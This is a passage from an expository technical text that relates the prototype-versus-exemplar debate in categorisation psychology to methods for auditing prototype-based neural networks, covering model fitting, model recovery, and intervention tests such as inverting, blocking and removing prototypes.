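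Another common safeguard is the Akaike information criterion, $2k - 2\ln L$, where $k$ is the number of parameters and $L$ is the highest likelihood the model reaches. Lower values are better, so an extra parameter has to raise $\ln L$ by more than 1 to be worth adding. This penalty has little effect for a network, because an auditor can easily collect a hundred thousand responses, and differences in $\ln L$ grow with the number of responses while the penalty stays the same. Testing the models on held-out items is a better safeguard, provided that all altered copies of a photograph stay on the same side of the split.

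The number of parameters rises quickly with the number of features. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, the animals varied on eight features, and the prototype model had nine parameters per person, one for sensitivity and eight for attention. With 128 features it would have 129. If it also had separate attention weights for each of 200 species, the total would be more than 25,000.

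An auditor can also conclude little from one model's good fit without knowing how well its rivals fit. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* notes that the fits of the two models tend to be correlated. Neither can predict the answers of someone who guesses, and both improve as the person learns, because items close to a category's examples are mostly close to its average too. *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior*, a study of autistic adolescents, therefore set two conditions for calling a strategy dominant. The strategy's model had to fit better than its rival, and it had to fit the person's real answers better than it fitted nearly all of 10,000 shuffled versions of them. The second condition is too easy for an accurate network to meet, since almost any similarity model will fit the network's real answers better than shuffled ones. A plain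 weighted sum of the same features is a harder baseline to beat.

### The response-scaling parameter

Adding the exponent $\gamma$, which makes an exemplar model's answers more decisive, changed the comparison between the exemplar and prototype theories. Without $\gamma$, the exemplar model's sensitivity parameter controls both how far each example's influence spreads and how confident the answers are, so the model has trouble fitting a learner who generalises broadly and answers firmly. The standard prototype model gains nothing from $\gamma$, as noted earlier, so comparisons without it put the exemplar model at a disadvantage.

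Smith and Minda objected in 2002 that the added parameter, $\gamma$, steepens typicality gradients and can be "tantamount to adding a prototype". Navarro (2006), in *On the Interaction Between Exemplar-Based Concepts and a Response Scaling Process*, distinguishes three interpretations of $\gamma$. In the first, it describes how a person decides. The person stores only examples and recalls them one at a time, recalling those more similar to the item more often. Each recalled example counts as one step towards its category, and the person answers when one category is $\gamma$ steps ahead. For the item 0101, each recalled example favours A with probability 61 per cent. Waiting for a lead of three steps raises the probability of answering A to 79 per cent, the same value the formula gives with $\gamma = 3$.

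On the other two interpretations, $\gamma$ changes how similarity to a category builds up, or even what the category contains. The last idea sounds odd, but a little algebra supports it. Suppose that similarity follows a bell curve, a category has two exemplars at $a$ and $b$, and $\gamma$ is 2. Squaring the summed similarity gives

$$\left(e^{-c(x-a)^2}+e^{-c(x-b)^2}\right)^2 = e^{-2c(x-a)^2}+e^{-2c(x-b)^2}+2e^{-c(a-b)^2/2}\,e^{-2c(x-m)^2}$$

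where $m$ is the midpoint between $a$ and $b$. The last term is a third bell curve, centred on the average of the two exemplars, and it is largest when they are close together. A model that stores only $a$ and $b$ therefore responds as if it had stored their average as well.

If the other parameters stay fixed, however, $\gamma$ cannot change the order in which a model ranks items, because the probability of A always rises with the ratio of the two summed similarities. It affects comparisons of steepness, such as typicality gradients, but not of order, such as A1 against A2 in the 5-4 structure. This is one reason to follow Wills and Pothos, who prefer counting a model's correct predictions about order to measuring how small its error can become. In an audit, $\gamma$ plays the same role as the temperature of a softmax, a number that divides the scores before they become probabilities. Every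 model with more than one stored point per class should include $\gamma$.

### Thirty data sets and two readings of them

Much of the evidence for exemplar models came from fits to the 5-4 category structure. In *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000), Smith and Minda reanalysed 30 uses of it from eight articles. They repeated their suspicion that its small, difficult categories encourage people to memorise, so results from it might generalise poorly to other categories.

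They also argued that exemplar models fit these data better only because they reproduce people's higher accuracy on trained items. Other models fit equally well once they can do the same. Smith and Minda gave a prototype model this ability by adding a simple memory that either retrieves a trained item or does not, and that has no effect on similar items. If a learner retrieves each trained item 60 per cent of the time and otherwise compares it with the prototypes, the similarities used earlier give a rise in accuracy from 50 to 80 per cent on A2 and from 92 to 97 per cent on A1.

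Such a model can reproduce the training advantage, but it still ranks A1 above A2, so the order of those two items matters more than the overall fit. Smith and Minda reported that an important qualitative prediction of exemplar theory, presumably the reverse order, did not hold overall.

Nosofsky (2000), in *Exemplar representation without generalization?*, replied that many of the 30 data sets could not distinguish the models, often because the experiment had not really tested the 5-4 structure. In six data sets, for instance, people had first learned which individual feature values were typical of each category. He also found the all-or-none memory implausible. The two sides disagreed about which experiments fairly tested exemplar models, with Smith and Minda listing 12 and Nosofsky nine, eight of them in common.

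### Models between the extremes

In 2006, Vanpaemel and colleagues fitted many more models to the same 30 data sets. Their method, the varying abstraction model, divides the members of a category into groups and replaces each group with its average. Putting all members in one group gives the prototype model, and putting each member in its own group gives the exemplar model. Every other division gives a model in between, which compares a new item with several averages. There are 52 ways to divide five items and 15 ways to divide four, so the 5-4 structure yields 52 × 15, or 780, models.

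For example, one of these models keeps A1 (1110) on its own, averages A2 (1010) with A5 (0111), and averages A3 (1011) with A4 (1101). Category A then has three centres, at 1110, (½, ½, 1, ½) and (1, ½, ½, 1). The rest of the calculation is the same as in the exemplar model, with averages in place of some of the examples.

A model that stores more than a prototype model but less than an exemplar model can make predictions outside the range between theirs. In the six-item example, one such model averages 1111 with 1110 in category A and 0000 with 0011 in category B. It assigns the exception 0001 to A with probability 76 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the model with one average per category and 62 per cent for the exemplar model. In the exemplar model, 0000 and 0011 are each one feature away from 0001 and contribute 0.30 apiece to B. Their average is just as far away but contributes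 0.30 only once. Weighting each centre by the number of examples it replaced returns the probability to 62 per cent. An auditor who uses such models should try both the weighted and unweighted versions.

Vanpaemel and colleagues fitted all 780 models to each data set. Every model had the same five free parameters (three attention weights, the sensitivity and a general preference for one category) and none had $\gamma$. They ranked the models on each data set and then averaged each model's position:

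| Data sets | Exemplar model: overall place (average position) | Prototype model: overall place (average position) |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 1st (82.6) | 155th (251.7) |
| Nine standard versions of the task | 1st (6.2) | 396th (400.4) |
| Three with instructions to use a prototype or rule | 1st (12.3) | 357th (363.3) |
| Two from early in learning | 5th (19.0) | 640th (528.0) |
| Three with a response deadline | 81st (138.0) | 2nd (13.0) |

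The exemplar model had the best average rank but was the best model for only two data sets. The prototype model was never the best, and 25 different models were best at least once. A model can rank first on average without often being the best, because when 780 similar models are compared, one of them will usually fit the chance features of a particular data set better than the model that is right in general. Being the best model for a single data set is therefore weak evidence that a model is right in general.

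When only the two traditional models were compared, the prototype model fitted better in nine of the 30 data sets. Three of these came from experiments with a response deadline, and Vanpaemel and colleagues had set the other six aside as doubtful versions of the 5-4 structure. The prototype model's credible successes are therefore limited to people responding under a deadline. Even for them, a slightly richer model with two averages for category A and one for category B fitted better.

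The early-learning result does not contradict Smith and Minda's experiments, in which beginners responded in a prototype-like way only when the categories were large. But the reanalysis cannot test their objection that the category structure encourages memorising, because all 30 data sets use that structure.

The ranking also did not account for the models' flexibility. Pitt, Myung and Zhang estimated in 2002 that the exemplar model is about 1.8 times as complex as the prototype model, meaning roughly that it can produce 1.8 times as many distinguishable patterns of answers. This corresponds to a penalty of only about 0.6 in natural log-likelihood, which is too small to explain a large difference in likelihood but enough to reverse a close result.

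### Natural images and the choice of feature space

The feature space is fairly clear in experiments with four yes-or-no features, but photographs do not come with a list of dimensions. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, took the dimensions from computer vision and tested the two theories on a much larger scale. They collected 511,400 judgements from 2,570 people, who sorted 10,000 small photographs into ten categories such as birds, cats and ships. About 50 people judged each photograph. Those people all agreed on roughly a third of the photographs and disagreed on others, which gave the models variation to predict.

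The researchers described each photograph in five ways: by its raw pixels, by a traditional measure of its edges, by the features of a network trained without labels, and by the final layers of two networks trained to classify. For each description, they fitted an exemplar model and three prototype models. The simplest prototype model measured plain distance from each category's average. The second gave each feature an adjustable weight, and the third let those weights differ between categories.

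The choice of features affected how well the models predicted people's answers far more than the choice of model did. All the models predicted well with features from the networks trained to classify, and poorly with the other three feature spaces. Within each feature space, the prototype models with adjustable weights did about as well as the exemplar model. Both exemplar and prototype models predicted people's answers better than the classifying networks' own probabilities did, mainly for photographs that people disagreed about.

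The same group's earlier reports had come to different conclusions. In *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) used more than 300,000 judgements and found that several models, including both prototype and exemplar models, predicted people's answers nearly as well as the reliability of those answers allowed. A conference abstract with the same title named a prototype model as the best overall and an exemplar model as the best on the network's most abstract features. In *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (2019), a preprint of the later article, prototype models outperformed exemplar models, but the published version calls them comparable. The best-fitting model changed with the features and the details of the analysis, so a claim that one theory fits better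 is hard to interpret without knowing both.

The prototype model does better with photographs than it did in the laboratory for a mathematical reason. Its boundary between two categories is usually flat, and in a space of few dimensions many categories need a curved one. In 128 dimensions, however, a flat boundary can separate almost any 129 points, whatever their labels. A prototype model cannot produce every flat boundary, but simulations by Battleday and colleagues showed the same trend. With complicated categories and few dimensions, the exemplar model became more accurate than the prototype model as the number of training examples grew. With many dimensions and many examples, the two models were equally accurate.

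The classifying networks' final features may also have favoured prototype models, because training had shaped those features so that flat boundaries would separate the categories. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that prototype models also performed about as well as the exemplar model on raw pixels and edges, which involve no such training. But an auditor usually studies a network trained to classify, so the concern applies in full to models fitted to its last layer.

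### Training the features and the categories together

If the features favour one theory, the obvious remedy is to train separate features for each. In *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020) replaced the last layer of two image networks with a set of adjustable centres for each category. They trained the centres and the features together, using only the correct labels. A network with one centre per category is a prototype model. They call a network with 5,000 centres per category, one for each training photograph, an exemplar model. They then compared the networks' probabilities with the human judgements collected for the 10,000 photographs.

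The better of the two image networks had an average error of 0.78 with its ordinary last layer. The error fell to 0.55 with one centre per category, 0.57 with 5,000 centres, and 0.45 in the best network with an intermediate number. All four were 92 to 93 per cent accurate. About ten centres per category gave the closest match to people, and about 25 gave the highest accuracy. Across the 90 networks of this type, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well a network matched people's uncertainty.

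The prototype and exemplar versions performed almost equally well, and both did worse than models that hardly anyone had defended in the original debate. An audit that compared only the two extremes would miss this. The exemplar model's 5,000 centres start from the untrained network's features of the training photographs, but training can move them anywhere, so a centre need not correspond to any photograph by the end. The name "exemplar" therefore describes only the number of centres, which is little help to a user who wants to see the case behind a decision.

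### Examples and averages in one tree

A learner may also store both examples and averages. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, from March 2026, describes a program that does this with a tree. Each leaf holds a single example, and each branching point holds a summary of everything below it. The program passes each new example down the tree. At each level, it adds the example to an existing group, starts a new one, or merges or splits groups, depending on which option makes the groups most informative about their members' features. To classify an item, it combines predictions from up to 100 points in the tree, giving more weight to the points that fit the item best.

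On Medin and Schaffer's 5-4 structure, the tree made almost the same predictions as their exemplar model, including the advantage of A2 over A1. The tree also learns Smith and Minda's exceptions late, so one system can produce the results that each side had used against the other.

But the late learning depends on a parameter that controls how much evidence the program requires before using a small group. Below 0.6, the tree classified the exceptions correctly from the first stage of training, with no prototype-like phase. The researchers set the parameter to 1 for one classic experiment, 0.1 for another and 2 for Smith and Minda's. Wills and Pothos had warned against refitting to each data set in this way. A mixed memory could explain the human data, but these fits don't show that a single setting explains all of it.

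### Fitting models in an audit

The auditor of a ProtoPNet already has one model that fits perfectly, because the network's own formula and stored prototypes reproduce every answer. Fitting other models tests whether a simpler or different description predicts the labels just as well. If one average per species does so on new photographs, the ten stored prototypes add little to the decisions beyond what an average would.

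#### Testing the method on known classifiers

Before fitting models to the audited network, the auditor should test whether the fitting procedure can identify the correct model. In model recovery, the auditor generates responses from a model whose workings are known, fits all the candidates to those responses, and counts how often the procedure selects the model that generated them. Navarro, Pitt and Myung (2004) developed a related method called landscaping, which measures the difference between two models' fits across many simulated data sets. Psychologists simulate people, but an auditor can build real classifiers by keeping the network's feature extractor and replacing its last stage, for example with one that uses class averages or one that stores every training photograph.

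The documentation of the CPM library, a software package for modelling behaviour, sets out the results with the true model in the rows and the recovered model in the columns. The table below is an illustration with invented numbers, for 100 classifiers of each kind:

| True classifier | Best fit: one average per class | Best fit: three centres per class | Best fit: all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
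| One average per class | 91 | 8 | 1 |
| Three centres per class | 24 | 58 | 18 |
| All examples | 2 | 37 | 61 |

The rows show how often the procedure finds the right answer, but an auditor who already has a result needs the columns, which show how often that result is right. Suppose that three centres per class fit the audited network best. In the table, 103 classifiers gave that result and 58 of them had three centres, so if the three kinds were equally likely beforehand, the result is right 56 per cent of the time. A result of "one average per class" would be right 78 per cent of the time. With numbers like these, the procedure can tell the extremes apart, but a result of three centres is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

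When recovery fails with human data, the cause is often too few responses. A network can supply as many as the auditor wants, so a failure usually means the models make nearly the same predictions for the chosen items. More photographs of the same kind will not help, but the specially constructed items from the earlier tests might. Recovery can also look better than it should, because the simulated classifiers follow one of the candidate models exactly, while the real network probably follows none. A stricter check computes similarity in one layer of the known classifier and fits the models in another.

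#### Choosing the models and layers

The candidates should include models between the extremes, but there are too many to try them all, since even a class of 30 photographs can be divided into groups in more than $10^{23}$ ways. In practice, an auditor can group each class's examples with a clustering algorithm and try, say, one, two, three, five, ten and all of them as centres. Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, describe an older psychological model, SUSTAIN, that sets the number of clusters automatically. It adds a cluster only after a surprise, such as a wrong prediction. An auditor could use the same rule, which would give few centres to ordinary classes and more to classes with exceptions.

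The auditor should then repeat the comparison at several layers. A class average will often fit well near the output of an accurate classifier, because training pulls the members of each class together there, so an equally good fit several layers earlier is more informative. ProtoPNet represents a photograph as 49 patch vectors, which means the photograph has no single position in feature space. One solution is to take the vectors for the same parts of every bird, such as the head, wing and tail, and join them into one longer vector per photograph. If the best-fitting model changes from layer to layer, the auditor should report the result for each layer, because an average over layers would describe none of them.

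#### Fitting each network separately

Bennett and Gobet complain that psychologists have mostly fitted categorisation models to data averaged over people, which can hide what individuals do. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* acknowledges this limitation in its own comparisons, for which only average human scores were available.

An average over training runs can distort typicality gradients as well as the results of transfer tests. Suppose an auditor trains 40 copies of a network and each copy stores a single prototype for a class, taken from a different training patch. The similarity of an input $x$ to the class, averaged over the copies, is

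$$\frac{1}{40}\sum_{j=1}^{40} e^{-c\,d(x,x_j)}$$

where $x_j$ is the prototype in copy $j$. Apart from the factor of 1/40, this is the exemplar model's summed similarity for a memory that contains all 40 patches. Every copy has a steep gradient around its own prototype, but the average can have the flat top that an exemplar model predicts. This could easily happen with ProtoPNet, because projection may pick a different patch each time the network trains.

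Averaging the responses of several trained networks preserves any order they all share, so if every network scores A1 at least as high as A2, the average does too. But averaging can change which model fits best, because fit depends on the exact shape of the responses. The auditor should therefore report how many of the trained networks each model describes best.

#### Reading the result

If the exemplar model wins for nearly every copy, on new photographs and at several layers, and recovery was reliable, the auditor can say that the network behaves as if it compared inputs with many examples. The auditor can also use the fitted model to predict the network's labels for new photographs. But ProtoPNet stores ten vectors per species whichever model wins.

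If the exemplar model fits better only on photographs from the training set, Smith and Minda's objection applies. The network may do better on the exact pictures it has seen without using them to judge similar ones. Training and new photographs are therefore worth fitting separately, with more weight given to the new ones.

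## Changing the stored prototypes to see whether decisions depend on them

A fitted model can predict a network's labels and still be wrong about how the network produces them. A more direct test is to change what the network stores and see whether its decisions change. Psychologists cannot rewrite a person's memories, so they have studied people with impaired memory and recorded brain activity while people sorted items. Neither kind of evidence has settled the dispute between exemplar and prototype theories, although both seem to be direct evidence about the mechanism.

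### Amnesia and brain signals

In 1993 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire gave people with amnesia the dot-pattern task described earlier. The patients classified the new patterns about as well as healthy volunteers, but in a separate test they were much worse at recognising individual patterns they had studied. Knowlton and Squire concluded that amnesia damages the brain's store for individual items but spares a separate store for category knowledge.

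Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki showed in 1998 that a single store of examples can produce the same results. They assumed that amnesia lowers sensitivity, making remembered items harder to tell apart. With this assumption, their exemplar model reproduced both the near-normal classification and the poor recognition.

In a small example, category A contains the six items that differ from 000000 in one feature, category B contains the six that differ from 111111 in one feature, and memory holds all 12. In the recognition test, a person chooses between a studied item and a new one, with probability proportional to each item's summed similarity to everything in memory. The table compares a healthy memory, in which one mismatch reduces similarity to 0.10, with a damaged one, in which it reduces similarity only to 0.30.

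| Test | Healthy memory | Damaged memory |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the prototype 000000 correctly | over 99% | 99% |
| Classify the new item 110000 correctly | 98% | 86% |
| Recognise 100000 as studied, rather than 110000 | 83% | 64% |

Recognition works when an item's perfect match with its own stored copy stands out from its partial matches with other items. Low sensitivity strengthens the partial matches, so the perfect match stands out less. The same partial matches do less harm to classification because most of them are with members of the right category.

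In 1995 Squire and Knowlton reported a harder case for this account. Their patient, E.P., recognised patterns no better than chance but classified them normally. An exemplar memory too poor for any recognition should also classify badly. But in 1999 Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery showed students no patterns and told them that some had flashed by too quickly to notice. The students still classified the test patterns well above chance, apparently by picking up the category during the test. E.P. may have done the same, in which case his score is weak evidence of what he stored in training.

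A brain region can track an item's similarity to old examples without influencing the choice, for instance because it helps the person recognise the item. Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova, in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* (2020), fitted prototype and exemplar models to people's choices and looked for regions whose activity followed each model's similarity values from trial to trial. In tests given during training, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the anterior hippocampus followed the prototype model, while the inferior frontal gyrus and the lateral parietal cortex followed the exemplar model. In the final test, only the prototype signals remained. Bowman and colleagues concluded that people can form both kinds of representation in one task. That may well be right, but the recordings don't establish that both kinds influence choices.

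Selective damage and correlated signals are therefore not enough to identify a mechanism. An experimenter would need to change what is stored, predict the new answers, and check that a rival mechanism would not give the same ones, all of which is possible with a network.

### Inverting the prototypes of a brain-signal classifier

Wyman and Hirshfield (2026), in *ERP-XTTN*, ran such a test on a classifier of electrical brain signals. In one of their nine data sets, 11 people watched a cursor move towards or away from a target. The classifier had to use 0.8 seconds of signal from three electrodes to tell whether the movement was an error. For each person, the researchers trained the classifier on everyone else's data.

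To make the classifier's prototypes, the software subtracts the average response to correct movements from the average response to errors and keeps up to four prominent deflections of the resulting curve. These prototypes are closer to a psychologist's abstract prototype than ProtoPNet's copied patches are, but each describes the difference between two categories rather than the centre of either.

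To classify a new recording, the software finds up to 14 peaks and compares the shape of each with each prototype. The match $m_{pk}$ between peak $p$ and prototype $k$ runs from 1 for the same shape to −1 for the same shape upside down. A learned attention mechanism gives every pair a weight $a_{pk}$, and the score is

$$\ell = s\,\frac{\sum_{p,k} a_{pk}\,m_{pk}}{P} + b$$

where $P$ is the number of peaks and $s$ and $b$ are learned constants. A second component measures how large each deflection is, and a logistic regression combines the two.

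Wyman and Hirshfield froze the trained model and altered only the copy of each prototype that enters the match, leaving the attention weights unchanged. First they replaced the prototypes with random noise of the same variance. This gives a baseline, because any remaining discrimination must come from the attention weights. Measuring this baseline is safer than assuming it equals chance, since it ranged from 0.46 to 0.56 across the data sets. Then they shuffled the match values, either between prototypes within a recording or between recordings. Finally, they turned the prototypes upside down.

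They measured discrimination by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct movement. Chance is 0.5, and a value below that means correct movements tend to score higher than errors. The table gives results for the matching component alone and includes two further changes they tried.

| Change to the prototypes | Cursor errors | Average of nine data sets |
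|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Replaced with noise | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Matches shuffled between prototypes | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Matches shuffled between recordings | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Turned upside down | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Reversed in time | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Each moved to the next prototype's place | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Inversion is a stronger test than noise. Almost any damage can reduce a classifier to chance, but performance should fall well below chance only if decisions depend on the content of the prototypes. In this model, however, the formula guarantees the reversal. Multiplying every prototype by −1 changes the sign of every match and of the weighted sum, which reverses the order of any two recordings. The area under the ROC curve therefore becomes 1 minus its old value, and the results for all nine data sets match this to two decimal places. The experiment usefully confirms that the software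 implements the formula, but the size of the effect is no additional evidence.

Reversing the prototypes in time made almost no difference, a result that could not be predicted from the formula. Each prototype covers a single deflection, which looks much the same in either direction. The match therefore seems to depend mostly on which way the signal moves at each electrode. The finer shape that a user sees in a displayed waveform hardly affects the score. On the cursor data, moving each prototype to the next one's place had the same effect as inversion, probably because neighbouring deflections there alternate between positive and negative.

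### A readout that ignores the match

Wyman and Hirshfield also trained a version in which an unconstrained learned readout replaces the formula and classifies from the attention weights. On the cursor data it scored 0.82, slightly better than the original's 0.81. When they inverted the prototypes, it still scored 0.82. Inversion also changed nothing on the three other data sets where they tried it.

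This control is the study's most instructive result. The two versions store the same prototypes, use the same attention weights and discriminate about equally well. A display of which prototypes each peak attended to would look the same for both. But with the learned readout, the decision depends only on where the attention goes, whereas in the other version it depends on whether the peaks resemble the prototypes. An auditor who relied on accuracy and the display would have accepted the same explanation for both versions, and it would have been false for the learned readout. The control also answers the objection that inverting prototypes would disrupt any classifier that contains them.

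The experiment is limited because the experimenters held the attention weights fixed, so a readout that uses only those weights could not have changed. The network calculates the weights partly from a second copy of the prototypes, which the experimenters left alone. The learned readout may therefore depend on prototype content through the weights. An auditor should first change one copy, to isolate a single pathway, and then change every copy and recompute everything that depends on them, as would happen if a developer edited the prototype.

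The complete classifier also needs its own test. On the cursor data it reached 0.84, while the matching component alone reached 0.81 and the size component alone 0.82. Because either component is nearly sufficient, inverting the prototypes used for matching could leave most of the final labels unchanged. Wyman and Hirshfield tested the size component separately by measuring each deflection 300 milliseconds too early. The best single measurement fell from 0.74 to 0.58 on the cursor data, but only from 0.79 to 0.77 on data from people's own key-press errors, so the evidence that the component measures size at the right moment is weaker for the key-press data.

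### Blocking prototypes in a language model

Similar interventions are possible in a network that generates text. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the attention mechanism of a small language model with prototypes, 32 in each of 12 layers. Each prototype is a trained vector, not a stored case or an average, and it controls a channel that carries information from words similar to it to later words. The researchers named prototypes by looking at the sentences that activated them most. In the tenth layer, they found one that responded to words such as "women" and "girls" and another that responded to words such as "man" and "boy".

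They then blocked writing to each channel and measured how much the model's probability for the next word changed. The table gives the changes for "women" relative to the original probability.

| Text before "women" | Original probability | Female prototype blocked | Male prototype blocked | Control prototype blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| … inequalities of | 3.2% | −16.6% | +17.0% | +2.3% |
| … empowering | 4.2% | +1.4% | +7.1% | +0.4% |
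| … rights of | 13.5% | −2.3% | −1.0% | −0.2% |
| … equal opportunities for | 10.1% | +3.5% | +2.2% | +0.5% |
| … climate change affects | 11.9% | −1.7% | −2.6% | −0.3% |

Yordanov and colleagues emphasise the first row, where blocking the female prototype lowered the probability by 16.6 per cent, from 3.2 to 2.7 per cent. The sentence in that row activated the female prototype more strongly than any other in the test set, and a language model wrote the other sentences to resemble it. In the other four contexts, the probability rose by 0.2 per cent on average, whereas one would expect it to fall in most of them if the prototype encoded the female concept, as it supposedly does.

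The results for other concepts vary. Replacing a "New Zealand" prototype with random values lowered the probability of "Zealand" in all four contexts, by 1 to 21 per cent, which is fairly convincing. For "COVID", the researchers trained the model three times and found a related prototype each time. In one of those models, blocking the prototype lowered the word's probability by 22 per cent in one sentence but raised it by 27 per cent in another. Both decisions depend on the prototype, but the increase is the opposite of what we would expect from its name.

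The interventions did little damage to the rest of the model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, usually changed by less than 1 per cent and never rose by more than 5.6 per cent. The control is harder to interpret because it was a single prototype out of 384, and the researchers chose it for having no clear connection with gender. If the test sentences hardly used its channel, blocking it would have little effect, regardless of what the female prototype encodes. It would be better to block many prototypes that are about as active as the female one in the same sentences, and check whether blocking the female one has an unusually large effect.

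### Removal scores for image classifiers

For image classifiers, researchers often measure how much performance drops when they delete the prototypes that contributed most to each decision. Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Patches*, did this for ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and a network of their own, PCMNet, which groups the features of larger parts into concepts. They ranked prototypes or concepts by activation multiplied by weight in the last layer, and then removed the top one or the top five. They included an ordinary network, ResNet50, for comparison. These are the results on bird photographs:

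| Network | Accuracy | Drop after removing the top one | Drop after removing the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 81.2% | 2.43 | 5.73 |
| ProtoPNet | 81.45% | 9.36 | 75.50 |
| PIP-Net | 85.0% | 5.13 | 92.83 |
| PCMNet | 84.7% | 55.13 | 89.88 |

The drops are presumably percentages of the original accuracy, since PIP-Net could not lose 92.83 points from 85.0. The score mainly reflects how concentrated a network's evidence is, although Alehdaghi and colleagues treat a larger drop as a sign of a more faithful explanation. The features of ResNet50's last layer completely determine its labels, yet removing five of them has little effect because there are about 2,000 others. In Alehdaghi and colleagues' experiments with PCMNet, removing the top concept caused a drop of 71.4 with four parts and 52.5 with nine, though accuracy was almost the same.

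Because the last layer adds up points from the prototypes, removing them can also produce large drops whatever they encode. Suppose each of the woodpecker class's ten prototypes adds 3 points to its total, and the nearest rival class has 22 points. Woodpecker leads 30 to 22, so removing any two of its prototypes leaves the label unchanged, while removing any three changes it. The same would happen if the ten prototypes were random vectors and the last layer had learned suitable weights for them. A removal score therefore confirms only that the computation passes through the prototypes, which is the weakest of the three senses in which a network can use them.

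The size of the drop also depends on how the prototypes are ranked. When Alehdaghi and colleagues ranked ProtoPNet's prototypes by activation alone, the drop shrank from 9.36 to 1.15 for removing the top prototype and from 75.50 to 51.96 for removing the top five. A prototype can match a photograph closely but contribute little to the decision because its weight is small. Their comparison included no random removals, so it does not show how much of ProtoPNet's drop would result from removing any five prototypes of the predicted species.

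### Redundant prototypes

Removing prototypes one at a time is especially misleading when several of them are redundant. Suppose a rival species scores 20 points and the woodpecker scores 29, with 4 points from each of three near-identical wing prototypes and 17 from its other prototypes. If an auditor removes any one wing prototype, the woodpecker still wins by 25 to 20, so the auditor might conclude that no wing prototype matters. Yet removing all three makes the woodpecker lose by 20 to 17. Keeping any one of them is enough for it to win by 21 to 20, so only a test on the whole group shows that the label depends on the wing.

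ProtoPNets can contain groups of similar prototypes. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows one species with six of its ten prototypes on almost the same wing pattern, and the American goldfinch with five on the background. The paper also proposes a diversity score, which falls when prototypes on the same part overlap or when prototypes are unevenly spread across parts. ProtoPNet scored 0.152. Lin and Wright's own design, which ties each of a class's ten prototypes to a different attention head and discourages matches with the background, scored 0.427. It was also more accurate, at 81.7 per cent compared with 76.1 per cent for ProtoPNet.

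The score compares only locations, though, and of two prototypes on the same wing, one might encode its colour and the other its texture. An auditor can check whether prototypes are functionally redundant by correlating their scores across many photographs. Prototypes whose scores always rise and fall together can replace one another even if they lie on different parts of the bird.

A prototype can be replaceable even if no other prototype duplicates it. Donnelly and colleagues kept a ProtoPNet's extractor and prototypes fixed and described all the settings of its last layer that fit the training data nearly as well as the best one. To remove a prototype, they looked for one of these settings that gives it no weight. Across three data sets and six extractors, they removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from each network without loss of accuracy. In one case, removing prototype 414 roughly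 doubled the weight of prototype 415, although the two were fairly different.

In a user study by the same group, 31 people looked for prototypes that responded to coloured squares, which the researchers had added to the training photographs of half the species. Participants removed an average of 81 prototypes each. Setting the weights of those prototypes to zero lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, but retraining the weights of the remaining prototypes reduced the loss to 0.5 points. The 6.4-point loss measures how much the original network relied on the removed prototypes. After retraining, the loss reflects only how much the task requires them when the others can compensate, so an auditor who retrains the last layer before measuring will underestimate the original network's reliance on them.

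Some prototypes are hard to replace. Donnelly and colleagues found that ten of the 21 prototypes in a network for classifying skin lesions ignored the lesion or duplicated another prototype. When they removed nine of the ten, accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. Their method indicated that removing the tenth would seriously harm performance, and when they removed all ten, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent. A network can therefore depend on a prototype that looks irrelevant to a person. But the last figure is for a network without any of the ten, so it does not show how far accuracy would fall if only the tenth were removed.

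### Why patching and removal disagree

In patching, a researcher runs a network on one input but gives one component the value it had on another input. Patching and removal are both common tests of whether a component matters, and they can give opposite answers. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, explains why for a simplified network whose score is a sum of contributions. If a component has the value $\alpha_A$ on input A and $\alpha_B$ on input B, and the score multiplies it by $\beta$, then the score on B changes as follows:

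$$\text{patching from A: } \beta(\alpha_A - \alpha_B), \qquad \text{removal: } -\beta\,\alpha_B$$

Patching measures how much a component's value differs between the two inputs, whereas removal measures its value on one of them, and either quantity can be larger. In Khemais's example, the network answers A when the score is positive and B when it is negative, and the score on input B is −1. Each of several components has the value 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, and $\beta$ is 1. Patching any one of them adds 1.5 to the score and changes the answer to A. Removing any one of them adds only 0.5, so the answer remains B. A researcher would therefore judge each component decisive from patching alone but dispensable from removal alone.

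Khemais attributes the disagreement between patching and removal to redundancy, since the remaining components preserve the answer when one is missing. Redundancy can have that effect, but his numbers give the same disagreement with a single component. If the rest of the network contributes a constant −0.5, the score is 0.5 on A and −1 on B. Patching the component then changes the answer on B, but removing it does not, because removal sets the component to zero, which lies between its values on the two inputs and is still too low for the answer A. Patching and removal can thus disagree because other components compensate or because zero is a poor stand-in for "no information".

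The choice of replacement value matters in ProtoPNet because every similarity score is above zero, and a score of zero would mean that the nearest patch was infinitely far away. The photograph of the red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 on the head prototype. If jays typically score 1.4 on the same prototype and its weight is 1, removing the prototype lowers the woodpecker's total by 6.5 points, while substituting the jays' score lowers it by 5.1. In this case removal exaggerates the prototype's importance. A sensible replacement is the prototype's average score on photographs of rival species.

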